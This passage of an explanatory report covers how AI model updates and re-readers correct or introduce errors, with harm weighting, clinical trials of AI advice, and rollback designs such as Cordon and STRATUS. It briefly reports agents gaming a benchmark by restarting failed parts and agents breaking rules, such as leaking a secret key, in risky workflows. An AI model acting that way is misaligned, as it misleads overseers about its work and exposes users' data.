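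New categories are a common source of negative flips. If the shop adds "partial refund" to "pay" and "refuse", the new version may assign "partial refund" to some claims that the old version correctly paid. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) try to protect the old categories' margins, meaning how far the right label's score exceeds that of the highest-scoring wrong label.

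1. During training, add a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories.
2. The old categories get no bonus, so the model has to learn a larger lead for them.
3. After training, remove the bonus. The old categories keep their larger lead.
4. Because the bonus leaves the new categories poorly learned, also train the model to agree with two others where they are right: the old model and a separate new one trained normally on all the categories.

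The bonus alone reduced negative flips on a large set of images from 9.15% to 7.71% but raised the overall error rate from 32.9% to 34.1%. Adding the fourth step reduced negative flips further and eliminated the increase in overall error.

The table gives one result for each method. The tasks differ, so the rows don't show which method is best.

| Method | Negative flip rate | New model's error rate | Main cost |
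|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement training (Yan and colleagues) | 6.44% → 2.35% | 30.3% → 30.5% | running the old model during training |
| Sixteen models combined (Yan and colleagues) | 6.44% → 1.70% | 30.3% → 26.0% | about 16 times as much computation in use |
| Old model picks the answer (Cai and colleagues) | 3.16% → 0.69% | 13.0% → 12.5% | both models in use |
| Interpolation (Schumann and colleagues) | 3.3% → 1.4% | 16.6% → 16.6% | none in use |
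| Margin preservation (Ricci and colleagues) | 9.15% → 6.09% | 32.9% → 32.8% | training one more model and tuning the bonus |

Agreement training can reduce accuracy by more than in the first row, where the two versions had the same design. When Yan and colleagues moved to a larger model, the method cut negative flips from 4.9% to 2.9% but raised the error rate from 25.9% to 26.5%, undoing part of the improvement.

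Most of these experiments involved classifiers or other small models. For models that generate text, Echterhoff and colleagues trained a small add-on to the new model. They trained the add-on to match the new model wherever the add-on predicted the next piece of text correctly, and to match the old model everywhere else. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%.

### Options for a rented model

A shop that rents a model over the internet usually can't retrain it or average its weights. It might instead try to predict negative flips, the claims that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong, and send those to the old version. But Sheng and Lu found no signal that predicted them across tasks and updates. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence separated negative flips from other cases fairly well among questions the old model had answered correctly. That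 information isn't available in live use, and without it the signal was only a little better than guessing. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a small set of programming problems. In the other two, the switch lost about as many right answers as it saved.

An update that teaches a model to decline some questions can cause a different kind of negative flip, because the model may decline questions it used to answer correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Jinyuan Zhang, 2026) sets a limit on these losses. A simple classifier uses the model's first output scores to estimate whether a question about a picture has a valid answer. If the estimate falls below a cutoff, the software replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". Zhang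 uses separate test cases to find the strictest cutoff that keeps the loss of correct answers within the limit.

With a budget of zero, the model lost no right answers on 5,626 answerable questions, and the share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined to answer rose from 55% to 62%. A budget of 0.5% lost eight right answers and raised that share to 74%. The classifier's usual cutoff raised it to 92% but lost 298 right answers. The same procedure with a budget of zero lost two right answers on another model and four on a third, so that setting doesn't guarantee that none will be lost. The method also can't correct a wrong answer to an answerable question.

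Closed commercial models generally don't expose the scores that this classifier needs. The shop could still apply the budget to another signal, such as missing documents, when deciding which claims the new version should pass to staff.

### A release procedure

The shop should first pin the exact model version it uses, where the vendor allows this, so that updates happen only when the shop chooses. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing such applications, recommends this and rerunning the tests after even minor version changes. The vendor's retirement date still sets a deadline. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source projects replaced models that vendors had withdrawn. For Anthropic's models, something had broken in 42% of replacements made before the shutdown and 63% of those made after it. The rates were 4% and 19% for OpenAI's models, and 33%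 and 29% for Google's. Late replacements may look worse partly because a breakdown often prompts them, but starting early also leaves time for testing.

Next, the shop needs a fixed set of past claims with settled verdicts. A random sample gives the negative flip rate, and a separate collection of critical claims shows whether the new version still gets those right. Both model versions should process each claim several times. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared single runs with ten runs per question for two versions of Llama. The single runs missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes they showed weren't reliable. Three runs per question were enough for a fairly stable estimate.

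The shop should set limits for high-stakes groups before it sees the results. If 24 of the 60 negative flips fell among 120 claims for more than £500, the update would newly get a fifth of those claims wrong, even though the overall rate was only 3%. Showing that a group meets a limit of 0.5% would again take about 600 claims from that group without a single negative flip. Cacioli found similar unevenness between subjects in Llama 3.1, which improved on its predecessor overall but got worse at physics. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes separate tests for each category of risk and supports this with a small trial, in which database and login code stayed stable between Claude versions while tasks with structured data changed much more.

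If the new version passes, both versions should then process live claims in parallel, with only the old version's verdicts reaching the payment system. Because there are only two possible verdicts, every flip shows up as a disagreement. At the rates in the example, staff would have to determine the right verdict for only 160 of 2,000 claims to find all 60 negative flips and all 100 corrections. Those counts are enough to calculate the negative flip rate and the change in accuracy. Calculating e or c also requires knowing how many of the shared verdicts were right.

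The last step is a staged release, in which the new version decides perhaps 1% of claims, then 10%, then half, then all of them. With 2,000 claims a month, the first stage covers 20 claims and would probably contain one negative flip or none. That is too few to test a 3% rate, but it can reveal a broken connection. In *When the Model Retires*, 8% of genuine replacements involved a silent failure, including a dog-breed program that returned "Golden Retriever" every time. The shop should therefore watch the mix of verdicts as well as error messages. The old version should keep running in the background at every stage, so that staff can go on settling disagreements and the shop can switch back if a group exceeds its limit.

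After the release, the shop should rerun a few fixed claims every day, because the vendor can change the model without renaming it. In the trial reported in *Test Before You Deploy*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test, but the function it wrote the next day failed one. Random variation could explain a single failure, so the shop should rerun a failed claim several times before blaming the vendor.

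## What each kind of change does to the final decision

Correction and introduction rates count every changed output equally, whether the change comes from a re-reader or a new model version. But a wrong output can still lead to a right decision, as the earlier example of the miscounted delivery days showed. Before accepting a revision, the shop has to work out which changes affect the final decision and how much harm each wrong decision does.

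### From a changed output to a changed decision

Software often turns an output into a decision by comparing a score with a cut-off. Suppose a shop uses a language model to read each claim file and report what it finds. The shop's software then adds 10 points for every refund the customer has had in the past year, and 20 points if there is no photo. It refuses any claim that scores 60 or more. One customer has had three refunds and sent no photo.

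| What the model reports | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Three refunds, no photo (the truth) | 50 | pay |
| Two refunds, no photo | 40 | pay |
| Four refunds, no photo | 60 | refuse |
| Eight refunds, no photo | 100 | refuse |
| Five refunds, with a photo | 50 | pay |

A new score changes the decision only if it crosses the cut-off. Misreading three refunds as two is therefore harmless here, but misreading three as four costs the customer the money.

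In the last row, two mistakes cancel out. Suppose a re-reader notices that there is no photo but still counts five refunds. The score rises to 70 and the software refuses the claim. Correcting a real mistake has turned a right decision into a wrong one, so the shop should measure c and e on the verdicts as well as on the facts behind them.

If most misreadings are off by one refund, they can change the decision only on claims that score 50 or 60, and staff could check those few by hand. But a misread digit can turn a three into an eight, which can change the decision even on claims far from the cut-off.

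### How many corrections one new error costs

The harm weight, w, is the number of corrections needed to make up for one introduced error. With it, the condition for accepting a revision becomes:

(1 − p)c > w × pe

Dividing both sides by pe shows that the revision produces a net gain only when w is below the number of corrections divided by the number of introduced errors. For the 2,000 claims, this limit is 80/54, or about 1.48. At w = 1 the shop gains the equivalent of 26 corrections, at 1.48 it gains nothing, and at w = 2 it loses the equivalent of 28.

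The 1.48 is an estimate from only 134 changed verdicts. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.05 to 2.1, so a shop that sets w at 1.3 can't be confident that the re-reader helps.

The best policy also depends on the weight, w. With the two gates compared earlier, accepting every revision is best only if w is below about 0.6. Gate A is best from there up to about 2.2, and the stricter Gate B is best from 2.2 to 10. Above 10, keeping the shop's first verdicts is best.

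Zhang gives a more general formula that also subtracts a penalty for running the revision, but tested only the case where w is 1 and the penalty is zero. The counts given earlier for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic (381 corrections and 44 introduced errors without the gate, 369 and 24 with it) can be used to try other weights.

| Harm weight | Net benefit of accepting everything | Net benefit of the gate |
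|---|---|---|
| 1 | 337 | 345 |
| 5 | 161 | 249 |
| 10 | −59 | 129 |

At a weight of 10, accepting everything does harm, while the gate is still well worth having.

### Setting the weight

To set w, the shop divides the harm a typical introduced error does by the harm a typical correction prevents. If the two kinds of error are equally serious and equally likely to be caught, w is 1, but often they aren't.

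Money is the easiest part to count. If the average refund is £40, a false approval costs the shop £40. A false refusal costs the customer £40. The customer also loses the time spent complaining, and the shop may lose the customer. If the shop counted only its own cash, it would record the false refusal as a saving, so it has to count everyone's losses. The shop can also spread its losses over thousands of claims, which the customer can't do.

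This is why false approvals and false refusals need separate weights. Suppose the re-reader's 134 changes divide as follows.

| | Wrong refusals | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 20 | 60 |
| Introduced | 40 | 14 |
| Net change | 20 more | 46 fewer |

If a wrong payment and a wrong refusal each cost £40, the re-reader saves £1,040. If a wrong refusal costs £100 instead, the 46 avoided payments save £1,840 but the 20 extra refusals cost £2,000, for a net loss of £160. The re-reader breaks even when a wrong refusal costs £92. Accuracy and the overall ratio of 1.48 are the same in both cases.

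A refusal that staff reverse the next day does less damage than one that stands for a month, so the shop should count the harm that remains after any successful appeal, including harm from the wait. Injury is harder to put on the same scale. If a customer returns a heater because it gave off smoke, a wrong refusal may leave the heater in use, and no plausible number of corrected £40 refunds makes up for a fire. A firm rule would work better than a weight here, such as sending every claim that mentions smoke, fire or injury to staff.

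An original error and an identical introduced one can deserve different weights if people catch one more often than the other. Suppose staff and customers catch half of the original errors before they cause harm, but only 20% of the introduced ones. Then 80% of introduced errors cause harm, compared with 50% of original ones, so w is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. That alone would turn the re-reader's gain into a loss.

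### What doctors do with right and wrong advice

Much of the best evidence on people who see an AI's advice before deciding comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered alone first, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their own answers.

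The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the advice. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones, so c was 51% and e was 4.4%. The result is a net gain unless a new error is counted as more than about 4.8 times as bad as a correction is good. Some changes might have happened on a second look without any advice, but the study can't show how many because every doctor saw the advice on every question.

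The next table divides the 736 answers by whether the advice was right. Its second and fourth rows follow from the published totals.

| Doctor's first answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |

Chanda and colleagues use two measures of appropriate reliance, which they take from Schemmer and colleagues:

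relative AI reliance = right advice adopted / cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = own right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

Both should be close to 100%. A person who accepted all the advice would score 100% on the first and zero on the second, and someone who ignored it would do the reverse. The doctors scored 64.3% (110/171) and 64.6% (31/48), so they made mistakes in just over a third of cases on each measure and, on average, did not lean toward accepting or ignoring the advice.

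Unlike c and e, these measures separate the person's behaviour from the quality of the advice. The advice was wrong in 9% of the cases where the doctor had been right. If it had been wrong in 30% of them, doctors who followed wrong advice equally often would have changed at least 10.6% of their right answers to wrong ones. If the shop's staff review the re-reader's suggestions, their introduction rate will therefore probably rise when the re-reader gets worse, even if the staff are equally careful.

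Doctors rated whether each cited source supported the model's answer, and they followed the advice much more often when they saw support, whether the advice was right or wrong. They adopted right advice 77% of the time when they saw support, compared with 34% when they saw none. When the advice was wrong, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases where they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 where they saw none. The groups are small, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Still, adding policy citations to a re-reader's suggestions may not make it easier for a shop's staff to find the errors.

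### Other trials of advice

In trials with language models, doctors have both ignored good advice and followed bad advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to a model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access, so the doctors who had it evidently didn't use much of its good advice.

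Another randomised trial, summarised by NEJM Clinician, tested the opposite danger by giving 44 doctors six fictitious cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT. The suggestions were error-free for one group, but the researchers had inserted serious mistakes into the other group's. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, and those with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so training of that kind didn't remove the problem.

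*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested a way to reduce automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of automated output. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three of them. One group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each piece of advice, this group also saw a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from the judgments of three other models. It scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

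The overall score doesn't show whether the doctors also rejected more of the right advice. This could matter a good deal in ordinary use, where advice is usually wrong less than half the time. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, there were 171 chances to adopt right advice and 48 to resist wrong advice. If each chance counts equally, a warning would have to raise resistance by about 3.6 percentage points for every point it lowered adoption, just to break even.

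*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which wrong advice had a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and, even among very experienced ones, from 82% to 46%. The system was simulated and didn't produce fluent explanations, so the result doesn't estimate the effect of wrong advice from language models.

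*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar split in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, where right advice multiplied the probability of a right decision by ten and wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people managed alone. (The factor of ten presumably refers to odds, since a probability can't rise tenfold from a baseline above 10%.)

A trial of PreA, a chatbot for patients moving from primary to specialist care, included a check for whether doctors copied from it in real consultations. According to *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

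### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Written cases don't reproduce the pressure of other patients waiting. The largest test in live care covered here, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. It studied AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. A green mark means the tool found no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician may open. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

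These colours are cut-offs too, and Penda had to adjust them. At first the tool raised red alerts for missing details of a patient's history so often that clinicians might have started ignoring it. Timing also mattered. When Penda tried running the check only as a patient was leaving for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back. A correction that comes after the decision may change nothing, even if the clinician agrees with it.

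Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, and 108 independent doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors of every kind.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided |
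|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Tests ordered | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

The last two columns imply that the share of visits with a treatment error, as judged by the raters, fell from about 57% to 49%. Even among visits where the tool's final mark for treatment was green, the raters found an error in 34%.

Because the study compares two groups of clinicians, it gives only the net effect, much as overall accuracy does. The tool may have led some clinicians to replace a right treatment with a wrong one. Any such cases are included in the reductions but can't be separated out. No type of mistake was more common with the tool. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven of them in the group with the tool. The reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but 12 reports are too few to rule out a rare harm.

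Clinicians also had to act on the alerts. In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, both in the group that could see the alerts and in the group where the tool ran silently. After Penda made the tool faster and began coaching clinicians, the share fell to 20% in the group that could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the other. The extra care made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without.

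Patients treated with the tool's help didn't clearly do better. Eight days later, 3.8% of them said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' reactions may also be a poor guide to the quality of a decision, because those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones.

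The study has other weaknesses. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The raters agreed with each other only moderately better than chance. They judged care from written notes, so fuller notes may have made it look better than it was. When GPT-4.1 did the rating, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% instead of 13%, perhaps because it gave better ratings to notes that a related model had helped to shape.

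### The later trial at Penda

A later trial focused on what happened to patients. Outside researchers led it, but some of the same Penda staff were co-authors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

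The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the range ran from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't show whether there is a small one.

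The notes did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts would call the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with the tool. Outcomes could stay the same even though the plans were better, because about 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure. Most mistakes in the notes therefore can't have led to a treatment failure within two weeks, just as most misread details don't push a refund claim over the cut-off.

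For some patients the change does matter. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and said she would have missed it on any other day. She credited AI Consult's check of her work, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. One such case could justify many needless alerts, which is a reason for weighting by severity, but a trial of this size can't measure how often such cases occur. The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

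Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged 91.8% mostly or fully safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases. So the more common failure at Penda was relying too little on good advice. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain why the tool's effect on patients was so hard to detect.

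### Whether new errors are harder to notice

If people catch introduced errors less often than original ones, w should be above 1. They may well do so, because a revised letter reads smoothly and staff may assume that somebody has already checked it.

Experiments show that how a chatbot talks affects how much people trust it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that a warm tone made people more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers. Whether people checked an answer depended mostly on the person: some always did and others never did. Liao and Sundar at Penn State found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Tools for verifying the answers restored some scepticism.

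The effort needed to check a change matters too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check, and that adding explanations doesn't reliably help. A re-reader that changes one date in a long file could therefore introduce an error that few people would make the effort to find.

But none of these experiments compares introduced errors with original ones. If a language model also wrote the first letter, the original errors are just as fluent as the new ones, so fluency gives no reason to expect a difference between them. Fluency would matter more where a language model revises the work of a person or a simple program. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls even the general link between fluency and automation bias plausible but untested in the studies it covers.

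Introduced errors may even be easier to find than original ones if staff see both versions with the changes highlighted, because every introduced error is then in the highlighted text, while an original error could be anywhere. So which kind is easier to find probably depends on what the reviewer's screen shows.

The shop could measure this directly by planting the same kinds of mistake in two sets of letters. In one set the mistakes would appear as original errors, and in the other as changes made by the re-reader. Staff would review both sets as usual, without knowing about the test. About 40 mistakes in each set would be enough to detect a difference in catch rates as large as 50% versus 20%. The two rates then give w, as in the earlier calculation. The shop would have to stop the planted letters before any reached a customer.

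### When nobody reviews the decision

In all the medical trials above, a clinician made the final decision. When software acts on every revision without that review, both the corrections and the new errors take effect. Chanda and colleagues' counts show what such software would have done with their 736 questions.

| Who decides | Corrections | Introduced errors | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
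| Doctors alone | 0 | 0 | 521 |
| Doctors who see the advice | 110 | 23 | 608 |
| Software that adopts all the advice | 171 | 48 | 644 |

Taking the doctors out would have added 61 corrections and 25 introduced errors, raising accuracy from 82.6% to 87.5%. The doctors blocked more good changes than bad ones, so the case for keeping a reviewer here depends on whether an introduced error does at least about 2.4 times as much harm as a correction does good.

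This arithmetic covers only exam questions, where a wrong answer hurts nobody. Researchers who count corrections and introduced errors in unreviewed output, as Zhang does, generally don't follow what happens after the answer. The Penda researchers followed decisions through to patients, but clinicians were in charge, and the researchers didn't separately count the decisions that the tool corrected and those it made wrong. We lack a study that does both for fully automated decisions, including how long each wrong decision stood and who bore the consequences.

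The shop could collect some of this evidence by running the re-reader silently alongside the first program for a month, as it would with a new model version, and having staff settle the disagreements. It can also contact the customers the first program has already wrongly refused, pay them, and ask what the delay cost. Until it has these figures, it should test its choice against a range of weights. A re-reader that is worth using only when w is below 1.5 is a poor candidate for unreviewed use if the shop can't tell whether w is 1 or 3.

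## Undoing changes and handling actions that cannot be undone

A shop can tolerate more introduced errors if it can find and reverse them before they do much harm. But undoing a whole revision also undoes its corrections, and some actions can't be undone, so the shop has to plan for reversal before it lets the re-reader act.

### What a reversal needs

An organization can reverse a wrong decision only if someone notices it, a copy of the earlier state exists, the organization can find the later steps that relied on the error, and someone has the authority and time to act. AI corrections and newly introduced errors differ on all four points.

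Staff can look for introduced errors among the verdicts that the re-reader changed. Customers may report claims that were wrongly refused, but probably not claims that were wrongly paid. When the re-reader corrects an error, somebody still has to notice if the shop has already acted on the first verdict. If the payment software has already closed the claim, changing "refuse" to "pay" won't get the customer paid.

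Keeping a record of the earlier state matters most when a change introduces an error. If the re-reader changes a delivery date from 9 May, which was right, to 3 May, and no other record has the right date, the shop needs the earlier state to restore it. The shop should also keep the wrong value that a correction overwrites, because it explains why the software refused the customer, and because the supposed correction may itself turn out to be wrong.

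An introduced error can affect only later steps, but a correction may arrive months after other steps have used the old value. In the earlier scoring example, the software added 10 points for each refund in the past year. A wrong payment would raise the customer's score on later claims, and correcting the first verdict wouldn't reopen those claims. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for AI agents, deals with this by recording which steps depend on which. When a step fails, the software traces the later steps that depend on it, then rolls back or replans that part of the work.

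An employee who spots a wrong refusal needs permission to pay the customer. Even then, a correction may come too late. If a customer has thrown away a faulty kettle because the shop refused to take it back, the shop can still send the money but can no longer inspect the kettle.

### Full rollback, selective rollback and rechecking

Suppose the shop discovers the re-reader's mistakes after it has processed all 2,000 claims, with 80 corrections, 54 introduced errors and 120 persistent errors. Its options give these results:

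| Policy | Introduced errors left | Old errors restored | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole revision | 54 | 0 | 1,826 |
| Full rollback | 0 | 80 | 1,800 |
| Selective rollback | 11 | 8 | 1,861 |
| Staff recheck every changed verdict | 0 | 0 | 1,880 |

A full rollback is fast and requires no judgment about individual claims, but it leaves the shop with 26 fewer correct verdicts. It makes sense as an emergency measure while the cause is unknown, or if a new error does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as an old one.

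The selective rollback in the table uses a checker that flags 80% of the introduced errors and wrongly flags 10% of the corrections, and the software restores the old verdict for every flagged change. This raises accuracy as long as the checker flags introduced errors at more than 80/54, or 1.48, times the rate at which it flags corrections. A checker built on the same model as the re-reader may not reach even that ratio. If the shop can trace the errors to one cause, such as a misread 30-day limit, it would do better to reverse only the changes that relied on that limit.

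Rechecking gives the best result here. Staff only have to settle the 134 changed verdicts, which would take about 22 hours at ten minutes each, compared with 333 hours for all 2,000. Even if staff got one in 20 of those 134 wrong, the shop would end up with about 1,873 correct verdicts. Letters would take longer because staff would have to judge every rewritten one. None of these options finds the 120 persistent errors.

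A full rollback becomes much less attractive after the shop has acted. Of the 134 changes in the earlier breakdown, the re-reader turned 34 refusals into payments, 20 of them correctly, and 100 payments into refusals, 60 of them correctly. To undo everything, the shop would have to ask 34 customers for their money back, including 20 with valid claims. It would also have to pay 100 customers, including 60 with invalid claims, which would waste £2,400 at £40 each. If it rechecked the changes first, it would only need to reclaim 14 payments and send 40 late refunds.

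Restoring a backup of the whole database also erases everything people have entered since the backup was made. A customer's new address would disappear along with the re-reader's mistake. The shop should instead restore individual fields, and only where the current value is still the one the re-reader wrote. If an employee has changed the field since then, somebody needs to compare the versions.

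### Keeping old versions and holding back new ones

All of these options except keeping the revision depend on a version history. The safest arrangement also delays the change until the software has checked it. For the shop, this could work as follows:

1. Before the re-reader starts, the software saves the current verdict and the facts behind it. The log also records the time and the model version, and the re-reader has no permission to edit or delete it.
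2. The re-reader writes its new verdict to a holding area. The live record stays the same, and any payment or letter waits in a queue.
3. The software checks the proposed changes together, so it can also spot an unusual number of refusals.
4. If the changes pass, the software updates the live record and releases the payments and letters. If they fail, it discards them, and there is nothing to undo.

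*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for AI agents that use tools. The agent makes its local changes in a separate copy, called "shadow state", while messages and other outside actions wait in an "effect outbox". The system also tracks which earlier results each new result came from, so it can check a task as a whole. In the paper's example, an agent reads error logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for a team chat. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but the message could leak the key.

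Without protection, the agent broke the rules in all 45 risky workflows tested. Methods adapted from existing defences stopped 14 of these violations in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. In separate tests, a typical rollback took about four milliseconds, and work could resume afterwards in all 15 checks.

These results support holding changes back, but they don't show that Cordon would catch a mistaken refund verdict. The workflows tested whether an agent broke a rule, and a polite refusal of a valid claim may not break any. The shop would still need a check that can detect a wrong verdict. Cordon can't roll back an outside action after releasing it, and can then only keep the records people need to repair the damage.

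Limiting permissions reduces how much the shop might have to undo. The re-reader needs to read claim files and propose verdicts, but not to delete files or change a customer's bank details. The shop could also let the payment software process small refunds automatically and require an employee's approval for large ones. The software must enforce this limit, because an instruction in the model's prompt can't block a payment.

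### The undo-and-retry rule in STRATUS

Some systems let an agent act, then undo the action if it makes things worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to agents that repair faults in cloud services, the rented computers and software behind many websites. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third tries to repair it and a fourth undoes failed repairs. Each attempt has four stages.

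1. The system records its current state as a checkpoint.
2. The repair agent carries out a plan of at most 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
3. The system compares the severity of the problem before and after. Severity is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines.
4. If severity is no higher than before, the system may keep the changes. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. The repair agent can then try a different plan from the original state.

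Severity may rise temporarily during a repair, for example from 12 to 18 while the agent moves work off a faulty machine, before falling to 9. The system keeps that repair because it compares severity only at the start and the end. It also refuses commands that have no undo, or replaces them with ones that do. When the agent tries to delete a file, for instance, the system moves the file to backup storage instead.

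The team tested the value of undoing on 13 simulated faults, using GPT-4o.

| Method | Faults repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying alone repaired only one more fault, probably because each new attempt began with the damage left by the last. The sample is small and GPT-4o is now old, but the difference is large enough to suggest that undoing helped. In a second benchmark with 18 faults, STRATUS repaired half. That result is less convincing because in eight problems the agent exploited a quirk of the simulation that let it clear the fault by restarting the failed part. A restart wouldn't repair a persistent fault such as a wrong setting.

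There is less evidence from live systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, classes the STRATUS results as benchmark evidence. It found reports of similar agents in daily use, but each came from the company that built the agent, and nobody had independently repeated the results.

The STRATUS rule has the same weakness as overall accuracy. If the shop measured severity by the number of wrong verdicts, the re-reader would lower it from 200 to 174, and the rule would keep the whole revision, including the 54 introduced errors. To protect particular customers, the shop would need extra conditions, such as requiring that wrong refusals not rise in any high-stakes group.

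### Compensating actions

The shop can't exactly undo a payment to a customer. It can only offset the payment with a second action, called a *compensating action*. A refund is also a compensating action, since it returns the money from a sale but doesn't erase the sale or give back the customer's wasted time.

Database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described a way to organise such actions in 1987. Their *saga* pattern splits a long job into steps and gives each step a compensating action. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. According to *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing harmful tool use, a system called SagaLLM applies the pattern to language models and generates the compensating actions when it sets up the job. A saga for one of the shop's refunds might look like this:

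| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the claim "pay" | Mark it "refuse" | An entry in the customer's history |
| Send £40 | Ask the customer to return it | The customer may not pay |
| Email a confirmation | Email a correction | The customer has already made plans |
| Put the returned item back on sale | Withdraw it | Somebody may have bought it |

As the table suggests, compensation can fail too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point and warns about retries. If the connection drops while the software is sending £40, the money may or may not have left. Retrying is safe only if the shop has evidence that the first payment didn't happen, if a repeat has no further effect, or if the system removes duplicates. The usual solution is to give every refund a unique number and have the payment service ignore any number it has already processed.

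A rollback can also cause an agent to repeat an action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's information and the state of the outside world. If the shop restores the agent's working record to a point before the payment, the payment still stands, but the agent no longer has any record of it and may pay again. ACRFence, one of the systems covered by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, guards against this by keeping a log of irreversible effects and checking it after a restore. This works only if somebody has identified those effects as irreversible.

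*Revisable by Design* counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensating would cost too much. By that standard, a mistaken £40 payment is irreversible if reclaiming it would take £60 of staff time. The shop can sort its actions this way before it automates anything. It can automate changes to stored verdicts, as well as small payments if it can afford to lose some of them. An employee should approve actions such as destroying a returned item that a customer may want back.

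Another option is to delay actions that cannot be undone. Holding every payment for a day would give staff time to recheck suspicious changes, but customers with valid claims would have to wait too. The delay helps only if staff use it to check the claims.

### Data that AI agents deleted

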